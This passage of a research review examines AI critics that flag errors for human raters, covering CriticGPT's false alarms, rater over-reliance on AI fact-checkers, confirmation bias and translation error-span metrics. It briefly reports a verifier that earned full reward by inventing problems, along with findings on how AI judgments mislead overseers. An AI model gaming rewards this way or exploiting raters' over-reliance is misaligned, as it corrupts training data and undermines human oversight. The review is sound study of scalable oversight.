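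The researchers expected raters to keep almost none of these false marks. For Chinese to English, raters deleted 82.3%, changed 4.9% and kept 12.8%. For English to German, they deleted 70.8%, changed 4.4% and kept 24.8%. A few raters account for much of what was kept, including one who kept 78.8% of the false marks. The median rater kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other.

A real critic's false alarm would probably be harder to reject than a random word with a random label, because a critic tends to object to something that could plausibly be wrong and may explain its objection. In that respect, the test underestimates the danger. But the false marks were mixed with many genuine ones from a careful rater, which gave people reason to trust the list. The exact percentages mean little because there was only one document per language pair. The large differences between raters matter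 more in practice, since a developer could use false marks like these to identify raters who accept the machine's marks without checking them.

### Why GPT-4 marked more than one group and less than another

The two translation experiments found opposite results. In the first, GPT-4 marked more than three times as many errors as people did, while in the second, people marked 2.7 times as many as the models. Both studies used the same GPT-4 method and translations from the same evaluation, so the difference must come mostly from the people.

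On the same English to German translations, Kocmi and colleagues' raters marked far fewer errors than the conference's MQM raters, even when they used MQM themselves and had experience with it. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the difference in raters. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar gap for English to Russian. They compared the conference's 2024 ESA ratings with those of their own evaluators and of 13 professional linguists, who used a new scheme called RATE.

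| Translations | Who marked them | Errors per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, 2023 | Eight bilingual raters, with ESA | 0.45 |
| | Ten professionals, with MQM | 0.53 |
| | Ten translators, with ESA | 1.00 |
| | GPT-4 | 1.51 |
| | The conference's MQM raters | 3.37 |
| English to Russian, 2024 | The conference's ESA raters | 0.65 |
| | In-house evaluators, with ESA | 3.34 |
| | Professional linguists, with RATE | 4.66 |

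GPT-4 marked more errors than the raters in the first experiment but fewer than the conference's MQM raters. Riley and colleagues used professionals like the MQM raters, which explains why their raters marked more errors than the models did. The German and Russian numbers aren't comparable with each other because the texts and segment lengths differ.

The time raters spent probably explains part of the gap. Popov and colleagues report a median of 34 seconds per segment for the conference's ESA raters, compared with about two and a half minutes for their own evaluators and more than six minutes for the linguists. The first two groups followed nearly identical instructions, so the scheme can't be the main cause.

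The slower raters' extra marks seem to contain real information and not just reflect fussiness. Popov and colleagues tested how many groups of significantly different quality the ratings could separate among eight sets of translations. The conference's scores separated two groups, one of which contained seven of the eight sets, while the linguists' scores separated seven groups. Random extra marks would not have done that. Kocmi and colleagues found that the conference's MQM marks overlapped with 93% of their ESA raters' marks, but that those raters' marks overlapped with only 29% of the MQM marks. The ESA raters were therefore mostly marking things that experts also considered errors, but missing most of the errors the experts marked. The measure counts even a single shared character as an overlap, which favors the longer list of marks.

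A critic's apparent value therefore depends heavily on which raters it helps. It can multiply the number of marks made by raters who work quickly and mark little, but careful professionals gain much less from it. For RLHF, the relevant comparison is with the people who will supply the ratings.

### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments have tested giving people recommendations and suggested answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal filings met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its recommendations, they matched or outperformed it on most requirements. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from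 wrong ones. The CriticGPT teams, by contrast, were no more comprehensive than the critic alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* is less encouraging. In this 2026 study, people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. When the model was right, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly, and 61% of people adopted the wrong suggestion. Developers most want human judgment on the questions a model gets wrong. Unlike a bare answer, a critique gives raters a reason they can check, so they might reject a wrong critique more often, but they might also find it more convincing.

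### From assisted ratings to a better policy

None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted ratings, so none shows whether a critic's help leads to a better policy. Saunders and colleagues named this as a next step. The translation studies had a different purpose, since their ratings are used to compare finished systems.

Helping raters find more errors may not improve a reward model, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers. If a critic made raters lower every score by 0.7 points, about the average drop for the model's summaries in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the order of the answers would stay the same and the reward model would learn nothing new. To help, the critic has to lead raters to prefer the better answer where they would otherwise have chosen the worse one.

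There is little evidence on whether a critic's help improves raters' comparisons. Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure this, but found the comparison task more difficult to work with and switched to counting critiques. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, raters who started from a model's marks agreed slightly more with other raters on which of two translations was better. For English to German, for instance, agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.63. The contractors who had to pick the correct program did not clearly benefit from help.

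A developer would also have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate for each additional real error the critic finds. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance in CriticGPT but did not know which setting would produce the best policy.

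## False alarms and over-reliance on critics

A critic that reports more problems finds more real errors but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues saw this throughout their work on CriticGPT. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention a given bug, and models that invented bugs more often were more likely to catch real ones. Developers can choose how many problems a critic reports, but someone still has to deal with the false alarms.

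### More comments, more false alarms

Force Sampling Beam Search, the search procedure that CriticGPT uses, lets developers change the length of a critique without retraining the critic. It works as follows:

1. The procedure adds the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it. It samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
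3. The procedure removes the token that ends each of the two, adds the opening marker again and samples four continuations of each.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has sampled four times in all.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28 candidates. The procedure picks the one with the highest *r* + *wn*, where *w* is the bonus for each quoted passage. Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. The second wins if 0.4 + 5*w* is greater than 1.0 + 2*w*, that is, if *w* is above 0.2.

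McAleese and colleagues tried four values of *w*, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique, and they use the one that averages four as standard. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but even its shortest setting averaged four passages, and ChatGPT never became as precise as CriticGPT. Search can adjust a critic's balance between comprehensiveness and precision, but how good a balance it can reach depends on its training.

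Contractors working alone raised the fewest false alarms and nitpicks, followed by the human-critic teams, CriticGPT and ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show these rates only in a chart, and they describe CriticGPT's as still quite high. The rate is the share of critiques with at least one false alarm, so it rises with the number of comments even if the comments get no worse. If each comment had an independent 10% chance of being false, 19% of two-comment critiques would contain a false alarm, compared with 41% of five-comment critiques. Contractors made fewer comments, which probably explains part of their low rate. When rating critiques, contractors also agreed less about whether one contained a false alarm than about whether it included a known bug, so the rates are somewhat uncertain.

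One of CriticGPT's published critiques shows why false alarms take time to check. A person had written Python functions to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT objected that the code discards the authentication tag, which the recipient needs to detect tampering, and that it imports its encryption library, pycryptodome, under the name `Crypto` instead of the library's preferred name, `Cryptodome`. According to McAleese and colleagues, at least one of the comments is a false alarm, but they don't say which. The complaint about the tag is right, but the one about the name is probably false, because `Crypto` is the normal name for pycryptodome and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition of it. The two comments sound equally expert, so a rater who doesn't know the library would have to look this up.

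### Why critics invent errors

Part of the explanation applies to all language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none. In one example, a DeepSeek model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was told to answer only if it knew.

Asking a model to explain what is wrong with a program also makes it more likely to report an error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared asking for a verdict alone with asking for a verdict and an explanation. On a set of short Python problems, asking for the explanation cut the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Force Sampling Beam Search also encourages the critic to report errors, because it makes the critic quote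 another passage whether or not anything is left to criticize. It relies on the reward model to discard the bad results.

The effect seems to be much smaller now. Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* With the original scoring, reviewers that had to explain and fix the code rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. With Farrag's adjudicated labels, they rejected 5.9%, and reviewers that gave only a verdict rejected 3.7%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real bugs that the original labels had missed. The reviewers' fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a program, but some of their edits broke correct programs that they had wrongly rejected.

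Rewards can also teach a critic to invent errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. The researchers first rewarded the verifier for matching an expert's score. On a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the right low score while making up the problems. To prevent this, they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and they added its assessment to the verifier's training.

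Instructions can make a critic more cautious about reporting errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prompts a math verifier to accept a solution when a suspected problem is ambiguous, and to object to a missing case only if it can name a concrete case that changes the final answer. This should prevent many false alarms, but the verifier will also accept incomplete proofs, which the prompt explicitly allows.

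Critics both accept wrong answers and object to right ones, and which error is more common varies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, in every pairing of models the researchers tested. In most of the wrong endorsements, the critic had accepted the answer's framing instead of checking it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for models that judge math solutions. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while another accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers given to the second model were artificial, which may have made them easier to reject.

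The same critic can reject correct solutions and accept flawed ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that works on open mathematical problems with the help of a critic. On one problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On another, the critic accepted a solution that the referees rejected for relying on an unproved claim. A developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error for each critic and task.

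### When most outputs are sound

When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a critic's reports wrong, as it did for He and colleagues' detector of misused variables. Suppose a policy writes 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty. The critic flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones. It then raises 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, so only 8 of its 26 flags are real. In general,

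precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *R* is the critic's recall and *f* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The same critic looks very different when errors are more or less common:

| Faulty outputs in 100 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 8% |

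If the policy improves and the critic stays the same, a growing share of the critic's flags will be false. Better recall does little to fix this. If 10 of 100 outputs were faulty, a critic that caught all 10 would still have a precision of 36%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. With recall still at 80% and the false-alarm rate at the 5.9% that Farrag measured for reviewers that explain and fix, precision would be about 60%.

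### When a comment is worth showing

Low precision may be acceptable if the errors are serious enough. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer. The expected value of showing a comment is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth showing if this value is positive, which means that

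*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose catching a bug now saves an hour later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. The flags in the example with 10 faulty outputs pass this test, because 31% of them are real, but they fail it when only 2 outputs in 100 are faulty. If fixing a problem would save only 4 minutes, a comment about it isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in the comments of a personal research notebook.

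The rule is harder to apply to RLHF. Nobody knows how much the policy improves when a rater catches one more error, so *S* is mostly guesswork. The damage *F* also depends on whether the rater believes the false alarm. If so, a wrong judgment goes into the training data; otherwise, the rater loses only a few minutes.

### Fact-checkers that show evidence or judgments

An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still mislead them. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research on helping raters, Bridgers (2024) explains how to detect this. Researchers compare raters' accuracy with and without help, separately for cases where the assistant is right and where it is wrong. Raters trust the assistant too much if its help makes them less accurate when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right.

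In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) applied this test to fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users, with reference labels from trained fact-checkers. They trained another Gemini model to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations as evidence, explain its reasoning and judge whether the sentence was accurate. They ran this model 50 times on each sentence and took the majority judgment. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence.

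The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary paid raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 participants in each and nobody in more than one. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs with arguments for opposite judgments. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters for three of the conditions.

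| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |

The figure with an asterisk follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Only showing search results and evidence, with nothing else, significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments improved accuracy more when the AI was right, but greatly reduced it when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence as well didn't prevent this, and showing a judgment and its confidence without the evidence also caused over-reliance. Accuracy also fell when the AI was wrong and raters saw either a judgment alone or evidence and reasoning without a judgment. Neither drop was statistically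 significant, but at least one came close, so the experiment doesn't show that either form of help is safe.

The raters over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them several times that it could be mistaken. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The raters who saw opposing arguments didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored the text because there was so much of it.

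Evidence no longer significantly improved the raters' accuracy once they had more practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted raters judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier raters had with evidence. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Companies often employ the same raters for months, so these results may be more relevant to RLHF than the earlier ones.

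Practice probably also contributed to the study's best result. Combining the AI's judgments with the majority votes of raters who saw evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, but some of those raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. When the researchers later used practiced raters without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the results, so the gain from combining people and AI might be smaller on new sentences. They also sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final judgment was right, although its evidence can be sound even when the judgment is wrong. This may be why raters who saw the evidence did no worse on sentences the AI misjudged.

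*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with this study, found a similar loss on other tasks. Raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. In one condition, they saw three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without the model's confidence. On items that the model got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the help made raters more accurate where the model was right.

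Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference. The assistant also had no web search, while the comparison model could search on two of the datasets. Even so, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the help was nearly harmless.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Raters might rely less on a model if they had time to check its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). Each participant answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It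 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of the two words that distinguished the choices.

The lists didn't help. Participants who had the lists answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups would have done slightly better by always agreeing with GPT-4. Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. In their written explanations, many took a failure to find contradicting information as support for the answer, which may be why their confidence rose. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

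Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. The subjects were also difficult for nonexperts, and the lists were not very good. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. Better guidance might have produced a different result.

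The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds a comparison group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others got only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best ones, but this is uncertain because the comparison group was small and not randomly assigned.

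Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, and suggested that questioning the model in detail had contributed. But in the 2022 study's transcripts for factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

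Much of the gain could come from a simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves no checking and adds nothing once the model knows more than they do. The transcripts are only indirect evidence, however, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if asking helped. For questions about long stories, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy.

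Presenting both sides may reduce over-reliance. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of them first read its arguments for each of the two answers. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong. But the model sometimes switched answers during the conversations, which makes this result harder to interpret.

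### From these assistants to critics

Neither Jain and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues tested a critic that only lists errors. Recchia and colleagues also warn that their results, which come from simple methods, two-choice questions and non-experts, provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

Trusting GPT-4 led participants to overlook errors because it defended the answer they were checking, whereas trusting a critic leads raters to accept false alarms because it criticizes the answer. A critic's comment also combines a judgment with reasoning, which misled raters in Jain and colleagues' study, and it often comes without independent evidence. In Riley and colleagues' translation experiment, raters kept about an eighth to a quarter of the false marks, even though these were random.

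In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers scored a research paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the narrower spread could easily be chance, but it would also fit with a shared critique directing everyone to the same issues.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a critic should supply evidence that raters can check, such as an input that makes the program fail. In the encryption example, a quotation from the library's documentation would have settled the question about the name. It is still unclear whether such evidence would reduce over-reliance on critics, and their later results suggest that practiced raters might gain little from it.

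Raters can also rely too much on a critic when it reports no errors. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers may start treating a review without comments as a guarantee. In the example with 10 faulty outputs in 100, the critic reports no errors in 74 outputs, and 2 of these are faulty. A rater who skipped all 74 would save a lot of time and miss only those two, but training a policy on the resulting ratings would not discourage the kinds of errors the critic misses.

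## Error marking by language models compared with human experts

When Riley and colleagues had translators correct a model's error marks, the translators could add errors the model had missed. Nobody adds missed errors when a developer uses a critic's marks directly as training labels, so it matters what a model marks on its own. Researchers study this by having models and people mark the same texts independently, then comparing the spans. The results depend heavily on how they compare the spans and on which people do the marking.

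### Scoring one set of marks against another

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" Suppose a person marks "I" and "Spanish", which have 8 characters together, and a model marks "speak Spanish!", which has 14 with the space. They share 7 characters. With the person's marks as the reference, precision is 7/14, or 0.50, and recall is 7/8, or 0.88. The character-overlap F1 is

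F1 = 2 × 7 / (14 + 8) = 0.64.

WMT25, the Conference on Machine Translation's 2025 competition, used this measure and, like Riley and colleagues, gave half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. If the person had marked both errors as major and the model had marked its error as minor, F1 would drop to 0.32.

Other rules give different scores for the same marks:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
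| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count shared characters | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Count marks that share at least one character | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Pair up the marks and average the overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last rule is called MPP, and WMT26 (2026) adopted a version of it. It pairs each of the model's marks with at most one of the person's, calculates precision and recall within each pair, and averages them over all marks, counting an unpaired mark as zero. The missed "I" therefore halves recall, even though it is only one character long. WMT26 also gives a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one. If the person had rated the wrong pronoun minor and the wrong language major, recall would be 1/1.25, or 0.80.

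Counting characters gives long marks more influence, and developers can take advantage of this. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a paper on translating dialectal Arabic and finding translation errors, reports that widening the system's marks raised its score by 0.009 under a measure based partly on character overlap, but by only 0.002 under MPP.

Even a fair measure produces low scores, because competent people often mark different things. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports such disagreement over texts that models wrote from structured data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, annotators reached 0.90 on which systems were better but only 0.37 on which tokens were wrong. They disagreed about what counted as misleading and where a span should begin and end. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers judged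 whole sentences, so they did not have to agree on span boundaries.

Researchers score a second person's error marks against the first person's, just as they score a model's. If two people reach an F1 of 0.45, a model that reaches 0.40 agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other.

Agreement between people is not an upper limit, however. Suppose people never mark a correct passage, but each of them notices only a fraction *p* of the errors, independently of the others. The F1 between two people is then about *p*, while a perfect critic scored against one of them gets

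F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

When *p* is 0.4, two people scored against each other get an F1 of 0.40, and a perfect critic scored against one person gets 0.57. The critic's recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.4 because the person overlooked most of the errors it marked. Errors that people overlook make a good critic look imprecise, but they can't explain why a critic misses errors that people did mark.

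### Models and crowdworkers on three tasks

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six models with people on three tasks and released more than 40,000 human and model annotations. In the first task, annotators looked for errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports by checking them against the data that language models had used to write them. In the second, they marked translation errors, and in the third, propaganda techniques in news articles. Marking propaganda is a different skill from finding errors, but it also requires locating spans.

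The researchers tested 230 crowdworkers and hired the 50 who passed to mark the texts written from data. Passing required an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own marks on five texts. Professional translators had marked the translations for the conference's 2024 competition, and experts had marked the propaganda.

Kasner and colleagues call the overall agreement between models and people moderate. When a match required the same category, the best F1 was 0.33 on texts written from data, 0.26 on translations and 0.14 on propaganda. The 0.33 is better than it looks, because three of the six models mostly matched or exceeded the crowdworkers' agreement with each other. The propaganda task had 18 categories, and models often confused related ones. Ignoring categories raised the best F1 on that task to 0.34.

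Part of the disagreement comes from conventions that can't be inferred without the guidelines. For instance, the guidelines allowed a forecast to round 10.71°C to 11°C. When the researchers removed the guidelines from the prompt, the F1 of Meta's Llama 3.3 on a development set fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

The researchers then judged 108 individual model marks on the texts written from data, without knowing which model had made each mark. Afterwards they judged 108 of the crowdworkers' marks by the same method. The table separates the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from the three others.

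| Source of the marks | Correct | Partly correct | Real problem, wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers (108 marks) | 45% | 4% | 16% | 29% | 6% |
| Models without reasoning (54) | 35% | 9% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Reasoning models (54) | 61% | 17% | 13% | 4% | 6% |

Overall, 48% of the models' marks were correct, about the same as for the crowdworkers. The reasoning models did much better than the others, with only 2 of their 54 marks plainly incorrect. On propaganda, the two groups of models did about equally well, with 28 of 54 marks correct for the reasoning models and 27 of 54 for the others.

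The percentages are rough. Seven people divided the reviewing without checking each other's decisions. They also sampled the same number of marks from each category for every model, which gives rare categories more weight than they would have in practice. Because they reviewed only the marks that were made, the percentages don't measure how many errors the annotator missed.

Some of the models' mistakes came from being too strict, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as a claim that the data contained no wind speeds when they did. Occasionally a model marked a correct passage as an error but gave an explanation that the passage matched the data. Most of these cases involved GPT-4o, even though the output format put the explanation before the mark.

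The review also showed that agreement with human marks is a poor measure of correctness. Across the texts written from data and the propaganda articles, the model marks that the researchers judged correct had a character overlap of only 24% with the human marks, or 51% when categories were ignored. A score based on matching human marks would have counted many of these correct marks as false alarms.

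Models were much cheaper than crowdworkers, who cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took an average of 129 seconds for each. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest F1 on this task, cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds. The crowdworkers would have taken even longer if they had been required to explain their marks.

### Models and professionals on translation errors

Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with the professionals who marked translations for the 2023 and 2025 competitions. Each row of the table shows the F1 between two people and the range of the four models' F1 with people.

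| Translations | What the F1 measures | Two people | Models and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023, two language pairs, MQM | Spans that share a character | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| | Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| | Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| 2025, 14 language pairs, ESA | Spans that share a character | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| | Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
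| | Major errors | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| | Minor errors | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

In the 2023 data, three of the four models came close to human agreement on major errors, but all four were far below it on minor ones. The gap also depended on the type of error. The models reached 0.32 to 0.37 on mistranslations, compared with 0.37 for people, but at most 0.06 on punctuation, compared with 0.28 for people. A developer who mainly wants to catch changes of meaning would therefore lose less by relying on a model than the overall scores suggest. But Almaghout and colleagues point out that as translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly account for the differences between them.

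The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, none of which was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low for GPT-OSS and left Gemini at its default. Since reasoning models did much better when Kasner and colleagues judged individual marks, these scores probably understate what the best critics could do. But the 2023 marks have long been public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

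Omissions, which leave no text to mark, are difficult for both people and models. On the 2025 data, people scored an F1 of 0.20 at detecting whether something was missing, and the models scored 0.07 to 0.15. WMT26 records omissions in a separate field for each translation rather than as spans. Inconsistencies can also be hard to mark. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which describes a WMT26 entry, leaves out inconsistencies that involve several passages when they have no single position.

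### The gap in the 2025 competition

The entries to WMT25 agreed with people much less than the models in the 2023 comparison did. Lavie and colleagues report average character-overlap F1 scores of 9% to 13% for the three main entries and two baseline systems, compared with 47% for a second human annotator.

The published human average of 47.48% is too high. Two of the 16 language pairs had no second annotator, and the average comes to 47.48% only if both are counted as 100%. The other 14 pairs average 40.0%. The table gives this average and some of the individual pairs. AIP is an entry made by prompting OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. GemSpanEval is a version of Google's Gemma 3 that its developers trained on the conference's earlier error marks.

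| Translations | Second annotator | AIP | GemSpanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Maasai | 93.4% | 28.3% | 35.4% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| Czech to German | 35.0% | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| English to Russian | 26.4% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| English to Japanese | 12.0% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| Average of 14 pairs | 40.0% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Human annotators agreed most when whole translations were unusable. Many of the Maasai translations were made-up text, and many of the "Egyptian" ones were in Modern Standard Arabic. Translations into Bhojpuri sometimes mixed several languages, and some Serbian ones used the wrong alphabet. An annotator can quickly recognize such a translation and mark all of it, which adds hundreds of matching characters. Without these four language pairs, the second annotator's average falls to 27%, compared with 11% for AIP and 10% for GemSpanEval,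 and the gap shrinks from 27 or 28 percentage points to 16 or 17.

The models did still fail on Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of these translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Their prompt told the models to score such translations zero, as people did, but the models scored them highly because their meaning was accurate. This also helps explain why the models fell far behind on shared characters in the 2025 data but less far behind on shared spans, since a fully marked translation contains many characters but only one span.

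The averaging method also matters. The official score pools the characters of all translations, so texts with many marked characters dominate it. When Lavie and colleagues instead calculated F1 for each segment and then averaged, AIP's score rose from 12% to 30%, while GemSpanEval's stayed at about 14%. The second annotator's published average was still much higher, at 72%.

In the same competition, models did much better at the related task of predicting which translation system people would rate higher, and systems based on large language models led the rankings. Disagreements about individual errors can average out over many texts, as with the human annotators who agreed on systems but not on tokens.

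### Positions that don't match the quoted text

Almaghout and colleagues asked each model to quote the faulty text and give the positions where it starts and ends. For every model and both schemes, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted text.

If characters are counted from zero, the word "Spanish" in "I don't speak Spanish!" starts at position 14 and ends just before position 21. A model that quotes "Spanish" but gives positions 12 and 19 has marked "k Spani". This probably happens because language models process text as tokens, not characters, so they have no direct count of the characters before a word.

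The researchers fixed this by ignoring the positions the models gave and searching for the quoted text instead, so the scores in their comparison don't include position errors. Software that used the stated positions would mark the wrong text most of the time, and using them as training labels would penalize the wrong words.

Searching for a quoted error can also mark the wrong place, because the quoted words may occur more than once in the translation. Almaghout and colleagues took the first match, which is wrong if a translation contains "the" five times and the error is in the fourth. GemSpanEval trained its model to extend a quotation until it occurred only once in the translation. AIP avoided the problem by having the model repeat the translation with tags around the errors. Kasner and colleagues did not ask the model for positions and located every mark from its quotation.

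### Weak models or a noisy reference?

Low agreement between models and human experts could mean that the models are poor at locating errors, or that the human marks are too unreliable to judge them by. Good evidence supports both explanations.

The human marks for some languages are certainly too sparse. In Kasner and colleagues' translation data, people marked nothing in 87.5% of the Japanese translations, and the average model made about four times as many marks as people did. Even if every human mark had matched one of the model's, about three quarters of the model's marks would have counted as false alarms. In the 2025 competition, AIP agreed with the first Japanese annotator almost as well as the second annotator did, so the test can't show whether the model or the annotators were wrong.

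Almaghout and colleagues also found that, for translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the human scores from two annotation rounds agreed about as well as chance or worse. Gemini agreed substantially better with one round than with the other, which suggests that one of them was faulty. The researchers propose using models to detect such problems.

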